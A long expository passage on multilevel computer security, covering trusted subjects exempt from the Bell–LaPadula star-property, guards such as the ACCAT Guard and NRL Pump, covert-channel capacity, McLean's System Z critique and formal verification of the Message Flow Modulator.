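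A second set of rules lists which types of process may use which types of file, and an exemption from the level rules does not override it. A print service with *mlsfilewrite* can write to a spool file of any level, but it cannot write to a user's documents unless another of these rules allows it. This limit is often more useful than the attributes, since *mlsfilewrite* on its own lets a process at the highest level write to a file at the lowest.

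The standard policy uses these attributes to let the CUPS print service read and write files of all levels, and to let *newrole*, the command that changes a user's level, set the level of the new process. The policy can also exempt an object instead of a subject. For example, programs at every level may write to the null device, which throws away whatever it receives and so cannot pass anything on.

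### The ACCAT Guard

Guards pass information from a higher classification to a lower one, which administrative programs are designed to avoid. An early example was the ACCAT Guard, named after the Advanced Command and Control Architectural Testbed, a US military research facility. It stood between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Rushby writes that messages to the highly classified system passed freely, but a person called the Security Watch Officer had to look at each message going the other way.

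A release goes through these steps:

1. A request reaches the guard from the high side. It may be a message to someone on the low system, or the answer to a question that a low-side user sent up earlier.
2. A program puts the text into a standard layout and checks it. Staff may also edit it to remove sensitive parts.
3. The Security Watch Officer reads the result on a screen and approves or rejects it.
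4. A trusted program gives the approved text the lower level and sends it to the low system.
5. The guard records the release, so that an investigator can later find out what went down and who approved it.

Only the fourth step violates the star-property. The guard ran on KSOS, whose kernel was designed to prevent this kind of flow from high to low, so the releasing program had to be exempt. The programs in the second step can run at the high level without an exemption, and if one of them fails to remove something, the officer may still catch it.

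The releasing program must work correctly, and the screen display and the storage of approved text must also be protected. Otherwise, another program could make the officer's approval meaningless by showing her something different from what the guard would send or by changing the text after she approved it.

The officer has to consider more than security levels. Landwehr notes that some documents are marked "Originator Controlled", which means that their author must agree before anyone passes them on. No clearance corresponds to this marking, so comparing levels would miss it. The officer also sees messages one at a time, but ten reports about a ship's fuel may be harmless separately and still reveal together where the ship is going.

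### What filters and reviewers miss

Guards commonly check each message automatically against a *word list*, which contains terms such as the code name of a secret project. If the guard finds a listed term, it stops the message or alerts the reviewer. This catches honest mistakes well. It does little against a hostile program on the high side, which can misspell the word, replace each letter with a number or describe the project without naming it. It also stops harmless messages when a code name is an ordinary word.

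*Fixed formats* are stricter. The guard accepts only messages with a known set of fields, and each field may take only certain values. A position report might contain a ship's number from an approved list, a latitude, a longitude and a time. The guard rejects everything else, so nobody has to think of every dangerous word in advance, but users can send only what the designers foresaw. A correctly formatted message may also contain values that are false or unfit for release. For example, someone could hide a secret in the last digits of a latitude.

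A person can judge the meaning only of what the screen shows her, and a file may contain much more. A word-processor document can keep deleted text, comments and the names of earlier authors. A black rectangle in a PDF may cover a paragraph that is still in the file. A program can hide 3 million bits, or 375,000 bytes, in a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels by changing the lowest bit of each pixel's three colour values. That is enough for a short book, and the picture looks the same.

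A guard can reduce this problem by releasing only plain text, or by building a new file from the parts that the reviewer has seen. Plain text can still carry some hidden data. If a hostile program can choose between two equally natural wordings at 20 places in a message, it can send 20 bits, and the reviewer will find nothing wrong.

### How much can a hostile program send?

The number of different messages a guard accepts limits how much information a hostile program can send by its choice of message. If the program can choose freely among N messages, each choice carries at most log₂ N bits.

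If a guard passes exactly one status code every minute, from a list of 16, a hostile program on the high side can send at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits a minute. That is 5,760 bits, or 720 bytes, a day. This is too slow to send many documents, but the program could send a 256-bit encryption key in 64 minutes.

Now suppose users ask for a 200-character free-text field and the guard allows 64 different symbols. Each character can carry log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so one message can carry 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, as many as the status codes carry in 300 minutes, or five hours. The encryption key would take up 43 characters.

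A reviewer who accepts only sensible English will lower this figure. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, 200 characters of natural prose could still carry about 200 bits, or 50 minutes of status codes.

These figures leave out timing. If the hostile program can also choose the second of the minute in which its code goes out, that choice adds log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits. The timing could then carry more information than the code. The guard can close this timing channel by holding each code and releasing it exactly on the minute.

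### The NRL Pump

Timing causes trouble even when all the data flows upward, which the star-property allows. Suppose a low system sends messages to a high one. To resend lost messages and to slow down when the receiver is busy, the sender needs acknowledgements from the high system, and these flow downward.

An acknowledgement can leak information even if it contains no secret text. A hostile program on the high side can send a 0 by acknowledging after one second and a 1 by acknowledging after two. A link that carries no acknowledgements prevents this, but then the low system cannot detect lost messages.

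Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed the Pump, a trusted device between the two systems, as a compromise in the early 1990s. It stores and acknowledges each message from the low side, and separately passes it to the high side. The high system's acknowledgements go only as far as the Pump.

If the Pump always acknowledged the low side's messages at once, its storage would fill up whenever the high system was slow. It therefore keeps a running average of the high system's recent response times and delays its acknowledgements by random amounts with about the same average. This keeps the low side sending at a rate the high side can handle, although individual delays on the two sides don't match.

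Suppose the average covers the last 30 responses, the high system normally takes one second to respond, and the Pump draws its delays from an exponential distribution, whose typical spread is as large as its average. If a hostile program delays one response by an extra second, the average rises by only about 33 milliseconds, which the low side would have to detect among random variations of about a second. The hostile program can still send a signal by staying slow for many messages in a row, but each bit then takes much longer. The Pump limits the leak without stopping it, because any device that adjusts the sender's speed to the receiver's reveals something about the receiver to the sender.

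### Cross-domain products today

A guard is now usually called a *cross-domain solution*, where a "domain" is a network or system with its own security level. *Transfer* products move data between domains, as the ACCAT Guard did. *Access* products let one person view several domains from one desk without moving data between them. Transfer products handle office documents, images, video and sensor data as well as short messages. Much of this traffic moves too fast for a person to read, so automatic filters often make the decision that the Security Watch Officer used to make.

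The US Department of Defense's Instruction 8540.01, issued in 2015, requires an organisation that wants to connect a guard to show a need for the connection, prefer products that have already passed assessment, and obtain approval for the particular installation. The NSA runs the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, which oversees this field and keeps a list of assessed products. Being on the list does not settle what a particular site may release through a product, because two sites can run the same guard with different filter rules, and one site's rules may be far too permissive.

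The NSA office also has a programme of stricter design requirements called Raise the Bar. Its best-known principle is RAIN, under which security functions should be *redundant*, so that one failure does not open the path; *always invoked*; *independently implemented*, so that the same programming error does not appear twice; and *non-bypassable*. The last two requirements correspond to different worries about the old guards, that a single releasing program might contain a flaw and that data might bypass it.

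Independent filters protect better than a single exempt program against a malformed file that exploits an error in the filter. They do not stop the hostile program with its 16 status codes, because every code it sends is valid and each filter will correctly let it through.

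## What do the security proofs still show when some subjects are exempt?

The Basic Security Theorem, the main formal result about the Bell–LaPadula model, shows that a system never enters an insecure state if it starts in a secure one and every step meets certain conditions. But a state can count as secure while exempt programs write secrets into lower-level files, so the theorem doesn't rule out leaks through those programs. A site that runs a guard or a downgrader therefore needs other evidence that its secrets are safe.

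### The theorem and its proof

The theorem sets two conditions on each *action*, which is a step from one state to the next. They apply separately to simple security, to discretionary security and to the star-property relative to S′, the set of subjects that are not exempt:

- The action opens no access that would violate the property in the new state.
- If a change of levels or permissions would make an access that is already open violate the property, the action closes that access.

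As McLean restates the theorem, a system is secure if and only if its initial state is secure and every action meets these conditions for all three properties.

The proof that the conditions are sufficient uses induction on the number of actions. The initial state is secure by assumption. Suppose the state after n actions is secure. The next state could be insecure only if it contained an access that violated one of the properties, either a new one or one left over from the previous state. The first condition rules out new violating accesses, and the second rules out old ones. The state after n + 1 actions is therefore secure, and by induction so is every later state.

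The theorem printed in the 1976 report was false because the report's definition of a secure system placed no condition on the initial state. A system could start insecure, move to a secure state, stay secure from then on and still meet the definition. Bell later accepted that the error "was real but not devastating", and adding the initial state to the definition fixes it.

Bell and LaPadula wanted to show that security is *inductive*, meaning that a designer can establish it by checking one step at a time. Even a system with two subjects, two objects and four access modes has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible triples, so it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of current accesses. The designer only has to examine the rules by which the system moves from one set to another, rather than every set. The 1976 report gave eleven such rules, modelled on Multics.

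In *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, Rushby (1986) rewrote the model in simpler notation, in which the rules exempt trusted subjects by skipping a check. The proof that a rule preserves security is shorter for these subjects because the definition of security requires less of them.

### The full argument for a secure system

To argue from the model that a working MLS system keeps its secrets, its owner needs four premises:

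1. The kernel enforces the rules, so programs can read and change objects only through accesses that the system has granted.
2. Every untrusted subject obeys the star-property.
3. Every trusted subject releases only what the policy permits.
4. No untrusted program can steer a trusted one into a wrong release.

Suppose text from a Secret plan turns up in an Unclassified file. It may have passed through several other files on the way, but at some point a program must have moved it from a Secret file to an Unclassified one. If the kernel enforces the rules and untrusted subjects obey the star-property, that program must have been trusted. If trusted programs release only what the policy permits, and no other program can mislead them, the policy permitted the release.

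This reasoning also assumes that untrusted programs cannot lower the labels on files and keep nothing in memory when they move to a lower level. It covers only the accesses the model describes, so covert channels need separate treatment.

The theorem bears only on the premise about untrusted subjects. It concerns a list of accesses, and a system could keep a flawless list while letting every program read the disk directly. Rushby calls the missing link the "Object Monitor Assumption" and notes that Bell and LaPadula left it unstated. He spells it out as three constraints on any operation that a user carries out:

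- Its output may depend only on objects that the user has the right to observe.
- It may change only objects that the user has the right to alter.
- The new contents may depend only on objects that the user has the right to observe.

A designer has to show that the hardware and the kernel meet these constraints, and the theorem does not help with that.

The theorem shows that trusted subjects obey simple security, which limits what a faulty downgrader can read. It does not cover what trusted subjects write, so it does not show that any particular release is correct.

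### How an untrusted program can steer a trusted one

Even a trusted program that works exactly as its designers intended can release the wrong thing if another program changes what it works on. The ACCAT Guard had to protect approved messages for this reason. Rushby describes an attack, which he credits to a 1984 paper by T. Taylor, that uses the model's own rule for changing the level of an object. With two levels, Unclassified and Secret, it could go like this:

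1. A trusted program running at Secret copies text from one Unclassified file to another, which is harmless.
2. During the copying, a hostile program running at Secret raises the source file to Secret. The rule allows untrusted subjects to raise levels, and the copier may go on reading because it runs at Secret.
3. The hostile program writes part of the Secret plan into the source file. The star-property allows this because the file is now Secret.
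4. The copier carries on and puts the plan into the Unclassified file.

Every state in this sequence is secure. The attack works only because the copier is exempt from the star-property. An untrusted copier would have had to run at Unclassified to write to an Unclassified file. The system would then have blocked raising the source file to Secret, because a subject running at Unclassified may not keep a Secret file open for reading.

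The copier's code contains no error. Rushby points out that the people who design and check a trusted program may easily overlook the possibility that levels change while it runs. The system can stop the attack by refusing to change the level of any object that a subject has open, but a reviewer who read only the copier's code would probably not see the need for that rule.

### If every subject is trusted

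Exempting another subject cannot turn a secure state into an insecure one. If a state satisfies the star-property relative to S′, it also satisfies it relative to any subset of S′, because there are fewer accesses to check. A designer whose program breaks the star-property can therefore always restore the formal result by adding the program to the list of trusted subjects.

If the designer exempts every subject, S′ is empty, and the star-property holds vacuously because no subject can violate it. The induction still works, with only simple security and discretionary security left to check. The whole system therefore counts as secure under the theorem, even though any program may write secret data to a lower level.

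The proof remains valid even if every program is exempt, because the definition of security applies the star-property only to subjects that are not trusted. A sensible designer would not exempt every program, but the mathematics sets no limit on exemptions. A claim that a system has been proved secure therefore means little without the list of exempt programs. The same theorem can hold for a system that exempts only a printer spooler and for one that exempts its mail system, its database and all its editors.

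### Who decides which programs to trust?

Landwehr found in 1981 that the model could handle reclassification, sanitisation and downgrading only through trusted processes, and that it gave little guidance on which processes deserved trust. The two findings together are worse than either alone, because offices that handle classified documents need these functions regularly, and the model provides for them only by switching off its main protection and leaving the designer to decide which processes to trust.

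Bell had asked for a demonstration that an exempt subject would not compromise information, but that requires defining compromise for the particular program. The definition is fairly easy for a printer spooler, which must not let text from one user's file end up in another's. It is harder for a program that sanitises intelligence reports, because compromise then depends on what a reader could infer from the remaining words, and security levels do not express that.

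Landwehr noted that the proofs for KSOS were meant to cover only its kernel, so the designers had to check its exempt programs by other means. He expected researchers to go on developing separate models for trusted processes. As an alternative, he described writing one model for a particular application, such as a message system, and including the operations its users need. The US government's National Computer Security Center later published *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (1992), which has a section on using exemptions responsibly.

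### McLean's reversed property

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory made two criticisms that apply to the model whether or not any subject is exempt. In the first, in 1985, he objected that some people had cited the theorem as a reason to prefer Bell–LaPadula to other models, as if its proof had shown that the model's definition of security was a good one.

McLean tested this by replacing the star-property with roughly its opposite. Under his "†-property", a subject may have write access to an object only if the subject's current level dominates the object's level. An editor running at Secret could then write to an Unclassified file, which McLean remarked might be the *Washington Post*. He called a state secure if it satisfied simple security, discretionary security and the †-property, and then proved a "Basic Security Theorem" for this model by the same induction as before, with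 the †-property substituted for the star-property.

A theorem of this kind holds for almost any property of a state. For example, if a system starts with fewer than 100 open files, and no action ever brings the number to 100, the system will always have fewer than 100. Rushby makes the general point that such a theorem exists for every property that one can effectively check in a state. McLean concluded that the theorem reflects how the model numbers its states and has nothing to do with security.

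He also thought it useless to designers, since it amounts to the observation that a system stays secure if it starts secure and no step makes it insecure. He worried most that researchers now expected every new security model to come with a similar theorem, and that proving it took time away from harder questions. They still had to find out whether a model's definition captured what people mean by security, and whether a real system met the definition.

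McLean added that Bell and LaPadula did not seem to have claimed that the theorem answered these questions. Bell agreed with McLean on the main point in 1988. He called inductivity "a pleasant characteristic" of a property but said it did not justify the model, since undesirable properties can be inductive too.

### System Z

The reversed property showed that the theorem could not establish that the definition of security was sound, though the definition might still have been sound. In *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), McLean argued that the definition was unsound. His counterexample, System Z, first appeared in June 1986 in a computer security forum on the Arpanet.

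System Z has a secure initial state and only one type of action. When a subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and every object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the access matrix and grants the request.

Suppose an untrusted editor running at Secret has the plan open for reading and requests to append to an Unclassified notice. An ordinary system would deny the request. System Z lowers the editor and the plan to Unclassified and grants it. All three are now at the same level, so both accesses satisfy the star-property. The new state is secure by definition, and so is every later one, although any user can now access the plan.

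McLean assumed for simplicity that no subject was trusted, so System Z does not depend on exemptions. The star-property applies to every program in System Z, and secrets escape because the labels have changed. At the opposite extreme, where S′ is empty, programs leak secrets because they are all exempt from the star-property, even though every file keeps its correct label.

Milder leaks of this kind occur under the eleven rules that Bell and LaPadula wrote for Multics. Rushby describes one that P. S. Tasker of MITRE discovered, in which a hostile program uses the list of open files as a memory:

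1. Running at Secret, the program reads the plan. It then opens some of a set of Unclassified files for reading and leaves the others closed, so that each file stands for a 1 or a 0.
2. It closes the plan and lowers its current level to Unclassified, which the rules permit.
3. It looks at which of the files it has open, recovers the message and writes it into an Unclassified file.

With 100 files, the program can send 100 bits each time. Clearing its working memory when it changes level does not prevent this, because the system itself keeps the list of open files. Every state is secure, and no trusted subject takes part.

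### The dispute over tranquillity

Some readers replied to McLean that the model already excluded System Z through the tranquillity principle, which forbids changes to the level of an object in use. McLean answered that the 1976 report does not mention the principle and that the report's eleventh rule violates it by letting subjects change the levels of objects. He thought a model without such a rule would be too restrictive to be practical.

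Bell and McLean were relying on different texts. Bell pointed to the first report, of 1973, in which the levels of objects never change after the initial state. *The Bell–La Padula Model* (1985), an exposition of the model, lists rules for changing levels among the differences between the fourth report and the first three. Rushby adds that some results in the 1976 report do assume tranquillity, as a mathematical condition without a name. So tranquillity was part of the model's history, as Bell said, but McLean was right that the 1976 report, the standard statement of the model, did not require it in its definition of a secure system.

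Others suggested that the eleven Multics rules were part of the definition, which would also exclude System Z. McLean noted that the report presents the rules as "one specific solution". Any system that followed the rules would also satisfy the definition automatically, so the definition would have no purpose.

Bell distinguished two versions of the tranquillity principle. *Strong tranquillity* means that the levels of objects never change. *Weak tranquillity* means that they change only when a subject authorized to change them explicitly requests the change. The weak version still allows downgrading but excludes System Z, where an ordinary request to open a file relabels everything.

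But weak tranquillity removes the leak in System Z by relying on trusted subjects to release only what the policy permits. Under the eleventh rule, an untrusted subject may raise the level of an object but may not lower it. Rushby calls this restriction "utterly essential" to real security, but observes that a system could drop it and still satisfy the formal definition. An ordinary editor running at Secret could then relabel the plan as Unclassified while nobody had it open, and every state would still count as secure. When the restriction is enforced, only trusted subjects can lower a label, so the plan is safe only if they do so correctly.

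### Bell's reply

In his 1988 paper, Bell replied mainly that McLean had misunderstood what kind of thing the model was. Bell compared it to Newton's theory of gravitation, which leaves out many details so that scientists can analyse the motion of planets. He and LaPadula had given "security" a limited technical meaning covering three properties, and they had said in 1976 that the ordinary notion had other aspects. If a designer also objects to mass downgrading, she can add a rule against it.

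Bell also argued that a mass downgrade can be legitimate. For example, soldiers observing the enemy from forward positions may carry a computer that has to destroy its secrets if they are about to be captured. It overwrites every file and then relabels the blank files as Unclassified. Bell wrote that many approved systems had such a function. The designers of such a system would want the model to permit the function, with limits on when it could run.

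He compared those limits to the refinement that produced trusted subjects, which had also adjusted a rule that was too simple. He traced that refinement to difficulties with MITRE's prototype of a secure UNIX system, not to the service programs of Multics.

The battlefield example shows that a system may need to relabel everything at once, and that the model can establish little about such an action. The downgrade is safe because the computer has overwritten the files, but Bell notes that the overwriting is invisible at the level of the model. A computer that relabelled files full of secrets without overwriting them would go through the same change of labels. The model has the same limitation with a trusted downgrader.

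Bell's other main argument was that McLean had only shown that two definitions differ. He compared this to three definitions of the greatest common divisor of two numbers that give different answers. Under one of them, 0 is a greatest common divisor of 4 and 6. The comparison arguably helps McLean, because it shows that a consistent definition can still be wrong for its purpose. Someone who needs a common divisor of 4 and 6 cannot use 0, which divides neither number.

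### Which criticisms hold up?

Proving the theorem for a new model gives no reason to trust that model's definition of security. McLean made this point, and Rushby and Bell both accepted it.

System Z is also a valid counterexample to the view that meeting the 1976 definition is enough to make a system secure. Bell did not defend that view, but others held something close to it. McLean quotes the Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria, the official standard for rating secure systems, as stating that the star-property "is sufficient to prevent" the compromise of information by Trojan horses. In System Z every subject obeys the star-property, yet a Trojan horse can still read everything. System Z is a much weaker criticism of the model when it is used as Bell described, as one tool among several, because a designer who represented her system faithfully would notice the action and ask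 whether anyone wanted it.

McLean went further and claimed that no definition based only on secure states could be adequate. Bell objected that a single example cannot prove a general claim. His objection is logically fair, but the reason behind the example does generalise. If states do not record earlier labels, no condition on single states can distinguish a Secret file that a program has just relabelled as Unclassified from a file that was always Unclassified.

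McLean's repair was to define secure actions as well. An action may open a new access only if it leaves all levels and permissions unchanged, and it may change a level only if it opens no new access and every existing access remains proper. System Z fails this test because it changes levels and opens access in the same action. But McLean admitted that his version still lets a subject lower the level of an object that nobody has open, which can lead to leaks. A modified System Z could reach the same result in several steps. He suggested that there may be no single definition of security, and that each application might need its own, perhaps with a security officer and an explicit downgrading role.

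This has little bearing on Landwehr's criticism. Requiring strong tranquillity would exclude System Z, but it would not help an owner decide whether a particular sanitiser should be exempt.

### The value of a conditional guarantee

The theorem and its accompanying rules still save much work. If a site runs 500 programs on a sound kernel and exempts ten, the star-property confines the other 490. Reviewers can concentrate on the kernel, the ten exempt programs and the ways other programs can influence those ten. The site can also install a new editor without another review if the editor gets no exemption and has no new way to influence a trusted program.

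How much work this saves depends on the size of the exempt programs as well as their number. Ten short programs that each perform one operation are far less work than one exempt database system with a million lines of code. Landwehr's warning about systems that rely heavily on trusted processes applies here, because each extra function users demand can add exempt code while the theorem still holds.

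The guarantee also limits the damage if an exempt program is hostile. Suppose a system holds Top Secret files and its only exempt program is a downgrader with a Secret clearance. The downgrader could release every Secret file it has permission to read. But simple security stops it from opening Top Secret files, and the star-property stops the other programs from copying Top Secret text into files the downgrader can open. As long as the kernel works and nobody lowers a label, only covert channels could carry Top Secret information to the downgrader.

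## How was exempt code checked, and how much of it was proved correct?

The planned proofs for KSOS did not extend beyond its kernel, but developers did formally verify some software that releases information. In the early 1980s, researchers at the University of Texas proved a 556-line message filter correct down to its source code, though the finished filter never went into service. Parts of SCOMP's trusted software outside the kernel were also formally verified.

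### Two stages of verification

*Causal System Security* (Millen, 1978) describes how MITRE and its Air Force sponsor verified a kernel in two stages. *Property verification* shows that the design has the required security properties. *Functional verification* shows that the code does what the design prescribes. Without the second stage, the code may differ from the design that passed the first.

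Both stages need a statement of what "secure" means. For a kernel, the general rule against downward flow can serve. A tool can apply this rule to every kernel function by comparing levels, without knowing what the function is for. A downgrader breaks the rule whenever it does its job, so verifying one takes three steps:

1. Write a specification of the releases that the policy permits. For example, text may go to the low network only if the security officer has approved exactly that text.
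2. Prove that the design meets this specification.
3. Show that the code meets the design, by a proof or by weaker evidence such as review and testing.

Nobody can prove that the specification itself is right, because that depends on what the system's owner wants to release.

Some programs need an exemption only because the star-property is a coarse test. Millen's example is a program with two instructions, one copying U1 to U2 and the other copying S1 to S2. It reads the Secret variable S1 and writes to the Unclassified variable U2, so it appears to break the star-property, but nothing from S1 reaches U2. He reports that kernel code usually fails the star-property for this kind of reason when tested directly.

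Millen proposed a finer test, based on what an observer can deduce. Suppose a system has two variables, a and b, each 0 or 1, and its only step copies a into b. The sequence "a = 0, then b = 1" can never occur, so anyone who sees b = 1 can rule out a = 0. If a is Secret and b is Unclassified, this deduction compromises a secret. In the program with two instructions, someone who sees U2 learns nothing about S1. Such a test could in principle clear an exempt program that handles several levels without mixing them, but not a downgrader, because anyone who reads the released text learns something about the Secret original.

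Even a complete proof about source code does not rule out errors at lower levels of the system. Millen points to gaps between the source code and the machine's instructions, and between the lowest level of instructions and the circuits. In 1980 Walker, at the Department of Defense, rated the specification and the source code as the highest risks, the compiler as a moderate risk and most hardware as a low one. Proving a compiler correct was then beyond the state of the art, so developers had to rely on testing.

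### KSOS and the ACCAT Guard

The KSOS plan was to write a formal specification of the calls that programs could make to the kernel, prove that this specification enforced the security policy, and then implement it. Walker lists "manual or interactive validation" for checking source code against a specification. This is a weaker commitment than a proof, so the plan did not promise a full proof even of the kernel's own code.

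These plans left out the exempt programs. Landwehr contrasts them with the plans for the Provably Secure Operating System, an SRI design whose developers meant to verify the specification of the entire system.

The ACCAT Guard ran on KSOS, and in Walker's account the kernel itself had to present each sanitised reply to the Security Watch Officer. A proof about how the kernel compares levels would not cover that display or the program that releases the approved text. Assurance about the Guard's releases required separate work on the Guard's software, and the plan for the kernel does not show how far that work went.

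### The Message Flow Modulator

The Message Flow Modulator is a filter between two computers that rejects any message containing a listed phrase and forwards the rest. The University of Texas group built it for the US Navy. Siebert and Good explain in *General Message Flow Modulator* (1984) that it was meant to monitor sensitive traffic from the Navy's Ocean Surveillance Information System.

The group used Gypsy, a programming language based on Pascal that lets a programmer write a specification of what each procedure must do. Gypsy's tools compare the specifications with the code and produce logical formulas called *verification conditions*. Proving them all shows that the code meets its specifications.

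Good (1984), in *Mechanical Proofs about Computer Programs*, gives the modulator's specification in essence as two equations. Let x be the characters that arrive, r the list of forbidden patterns, y the characters that go on to the destination, and z the characters that go to the audit trail. Then

y = f(x, r) and z = g(x, r).

The functions f and g determine every character of both outputs for every input, including badly formed messages. If three messages arrive and only the second contains a forbidden phrase, the first and third must go to the destination, each with a very minor modification. The second must go to the audit trail, with a description of the pattern it matched.

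Good sets out the main proof for a simplified filter and states that it applies to the modulator with small changes. The program reads messages in a loop, and p is the number of characters it has examined so far. The proof shows by induction that y and z are always the right outputs for the first p characters of x:

- At the start, p is 0 and both outputs are empty, as they should be.
- Each pass through the loop finds the next properly formed message and adds the prescribed text to y and z. If the outputs were right before the pass, they are right after it.
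- When the program has examined all of x, the outputs are right for the whole input.

The proof of the second step assumes that two smaller procedures, one that finds the next message and one that writes the outputs, will meet their specifications. The programmers must then prove separately that each one does. They can therefore check the overall design before they write the details.

The same group also verified an interface that sealed a computer's messages before they crossed the ARPANET, an early network that the designers assumed to be untrustworthy. Good gives these figures for the two projects:

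| | Message Flow Modulator | ARPANET interface |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of executable code | 556 | 4,211 |
| Lines of specification | 1,283 | 3,135 |
| Verification conditions | 304 | 2,600 |
| Supporting lemmas | 44 | 90 |
| Lemmas assumed without proof | 4 | 2 |
| Work-months, including design and testing | 13 | 52 |

The modulator required 348 formulas (304 + 44). The tools proved 146 of them automatically, and people guided the proofs of another 198. The group assumed the remaining four when it completed the modulator and proved them later.

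The interface has over seven times as much code, but its proof establishes less. Good compares this to the difference between y = f(x), which fixes y exactly, and y < x, which allows many values of y. The number of verified lines therefore means little unless we also know how strict the specification was.

The work was also slow. The modulator took 13 months of 22 working days each, or just under two lines of executable code a day. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would take one person nearly 20 years. Good warns that line counts are a crude measure, and his totals include the prototypes the group built to decide how the modulator should behave.

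An independent group then ran its own test scenarios on the modulator in a live setting. It passed every test on the first attempt, with no changes to the code. Good does not say how many tests the group ran, but the result is some evidence that the specification matched what users wanted, which the proof could not show.

### What the modulator's proof leaves open

The proof does not cover the compiler, Gypsy's run-time support or the hardware, and Good acknowledges that the proof tools might malfunction. He also warns that a specification may be wrong or omit some aspect of a program's behaviour. The modulator's specification describes sequences of characters, so it does not appear to limit what a hostile sender could signal through the characters' timing.

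A more serious gap is that the proof doesn't show that the list of forbidden patterns is adequate. It shows only that the modulator applies the list correctly, and any such list misses a secret whose wording matches none of the patterns.

The modulator's designers also did not have to rule out interference from other programs, because it ran alone on a small PDP-11 with no operating system beyond Gypsy's run-time support. A trusted subject on KSOS shared its machine with untrusted programs that might change the files it was working on. Although the modulator did the work of a trusted subject, it was not strictly one, because no kernel enforced the star-property on its machine.

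### A proved design with undefined filters

Siebert and Good later generalised the modulator so that one proof could cover a family of guards. In their design, a *filter* decides whether a message passes, and a *transform* may then alter it, for instance by encrypting it or changing its level. An operator chooses among up to five of each, or switches to manual mode to decide on each message personally and edit it before release. Siebert and Good write that manual mode offers much the same capabilities as the LSI Guard, for which they cite a 1982 work by Craigen. Their proof covers their own design, not the LSI Guard's code.

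The proof involved 51 verification conditions and 38 supporting lemmas. It also relied on two lemmas the group assumed, both stating that the time stamps on incoming data are in the right order. The proof shows that the modulator applies the chosen filter and transform to every incoming message and sends nothing else to the destination. In manual mode, it forwards a message only if the operator has approved it.

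This result holds for every guard in the family because the design does not define the filters and transforms. But the design permits a filter that passes every message and a transform that changes nothing. Siebert and Good note that a modulator with that pair simply connects the two computers. It would meet the general specification while sending every Secret message to the low side. The Basic Security Theorem has a similar weakness because it holds no matter how many programs the designer exempts.

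To complete the proof for a particular guard, its developers would have to specify, write and prove its filters, transforms and the other parts left open. Siebert and Good built a running prototype of one guard in the family to show what the design could do, but did not specify or prove the parts they added.

The two researchers' tools could not prove that the program always finishes handling a message, so they examined the design by hand and argued that a failure to finish would not release anything unauthorised. At worst, the destination would get nothing or only the first part of a message it was due to receive.

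### What the US criteria required

The Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria are known as the Orange Book from the colour of their cover. They rank systems in classes from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. They do not set a separate standard for trusted subjects. From class B2 upwards, the level rules must control everything that subjects *outside* the TCB can reach. A program that is exempt from those rules therefore has to be part of the TCB, and the requirements for the TCB apply to it:

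- For B2, developers must divide the TCB into largely independent modules, give each module only the privileges it needs, and have the system tested for resistance to penetration.
- For B3, they must also keep the TCB simple and remove code that does not contribute to protection.
- For A1, they must write a formal specification of the TCB and show that it is consistent with a formal model of the security policy. They need only an informal argument that the code matches the specification.

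The Orange Book mentions verification down to the source code as a goal for systems beyond A1, so a system could earn the highest rating even if nobody had proved the code of its exempt programs. The B3 rule also gives limited help with a large sanitisation program, which must stay in the TCB because a fault in it could release secrets.

The National Computer Security Center's 1992 modelling guide likewise places exempt programs inside the TCB. Its discussion of them, under the heading "TCB Subjects", separates identifying exemptions from using them responsibly. An evaluator can compare a list of exemptions with the system's settings, but to judge whether a downgrader uses its exemption responsibly, she also needs to know which releases it is supposed to make.

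NCSC states that the guide's recommendations add no requirements to the Orange Book and that other modelling techniques are acceptable if they achieve the necessary results.

### Least privilege for trusted subjects

*Least privilege* means that a program has only the access it needs for its current task. For a trusted subject, this means one exemption for one purpose, held only while the program needs it, with a record of each use. A downgrader that publishes an extract from a Secret plan could work like this:

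1. It reads the plan and prepares the extract without any exemption.
2. A security officer approves the extract.
3. The system lets the downgrader append to one Unclassified notice.
4. The downgrader appends the approved text, and the system withdraws the permission.
5. The system records the text, its destination and the name of the officer.

The 1973 Multics design could describe exemptions this narrow. A reviewer can then focus on the few lines of code that run with the exemption and on how the approved text reaches them.

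Such limits are difficult to impose on ordinary Unix systems because they have one all-powerful account, root. A program that needs a single exemption may have to run as root and receive all of root's powers. Secure Xenix, a 1980s version of Unix, split these powers up. *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium*, by Neumann, Bishop and colleagues, describes it as the only Unix-type system to reach B2.

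Even a narrow exemption does not control what the downgrader writes in the fourth step above. An audit record helps an investigator find an error later only if it is detailed enough. Siebert and Good's general design does not define what goes into the log, so a guard that recorded nothing could still meet the specification. A detailed log also needs protection. The Message Flow Modulator's audit trail contains the rejected messages, so uncleared users must not be able to read it.

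### Did the guarantees rest on unverified code?

Every system described here relied on unverified code if we count the compiler. That is as true of the kernels and the modulator as of the exempt programs, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone verified the exempt programs themselves.

The published plans for KSOS support the claim that the guarantees rested on unverified exempt code, but they were written before the system was finished and do not show how much of the kernel proof its developers completed. Multics earned a B2 rating in 1985. B2 requires a formal model of the policy but not a formal specification of the trusted computing base, so the rating is no evidence that anyone proved the exempt processes correct.

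Formal work extended beyond the kernel in at least one system, SCOMP. McHugh (1999), in *Gypsy and the GVE*, reports that developers used Gypsy to verify parts of SCOMP's TCB outside the kernel, and that the system earned an A1 rating. He does not say which programs they verified, or whether the proofs concerned specifications or code. The rating does not show whether the code was proved, since A1 required only an informal argument about it.

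The Message Flow Modulator is the clearest case of information-releasing software with a proof of its code. McHugh writes that it began as a research project and was later "redone as a fully verified product but never deployed". The Multinet Gateway, a network device, was in service during Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. Its developers specified it in Gypsy and wrote model code in that language, but translated the code into C by hand. Any proof about the Gypsy version applied to the working device only if the translation was accurate.

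According to Neumann and colleagues, a 1983 symposium paper introduced the idea of a formally verified workstation for reviewing and releasing documents. By 1984, many in the field expected source-code verification to be under control soon and thought that verifying compiled code would be the hard part. Neumann and colleagues write that those hopes were later "crushed", partly because of misguided attempts to create a verifiable form of the programming language Ada.

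## Can the exemption be made narrower or written into the policy?

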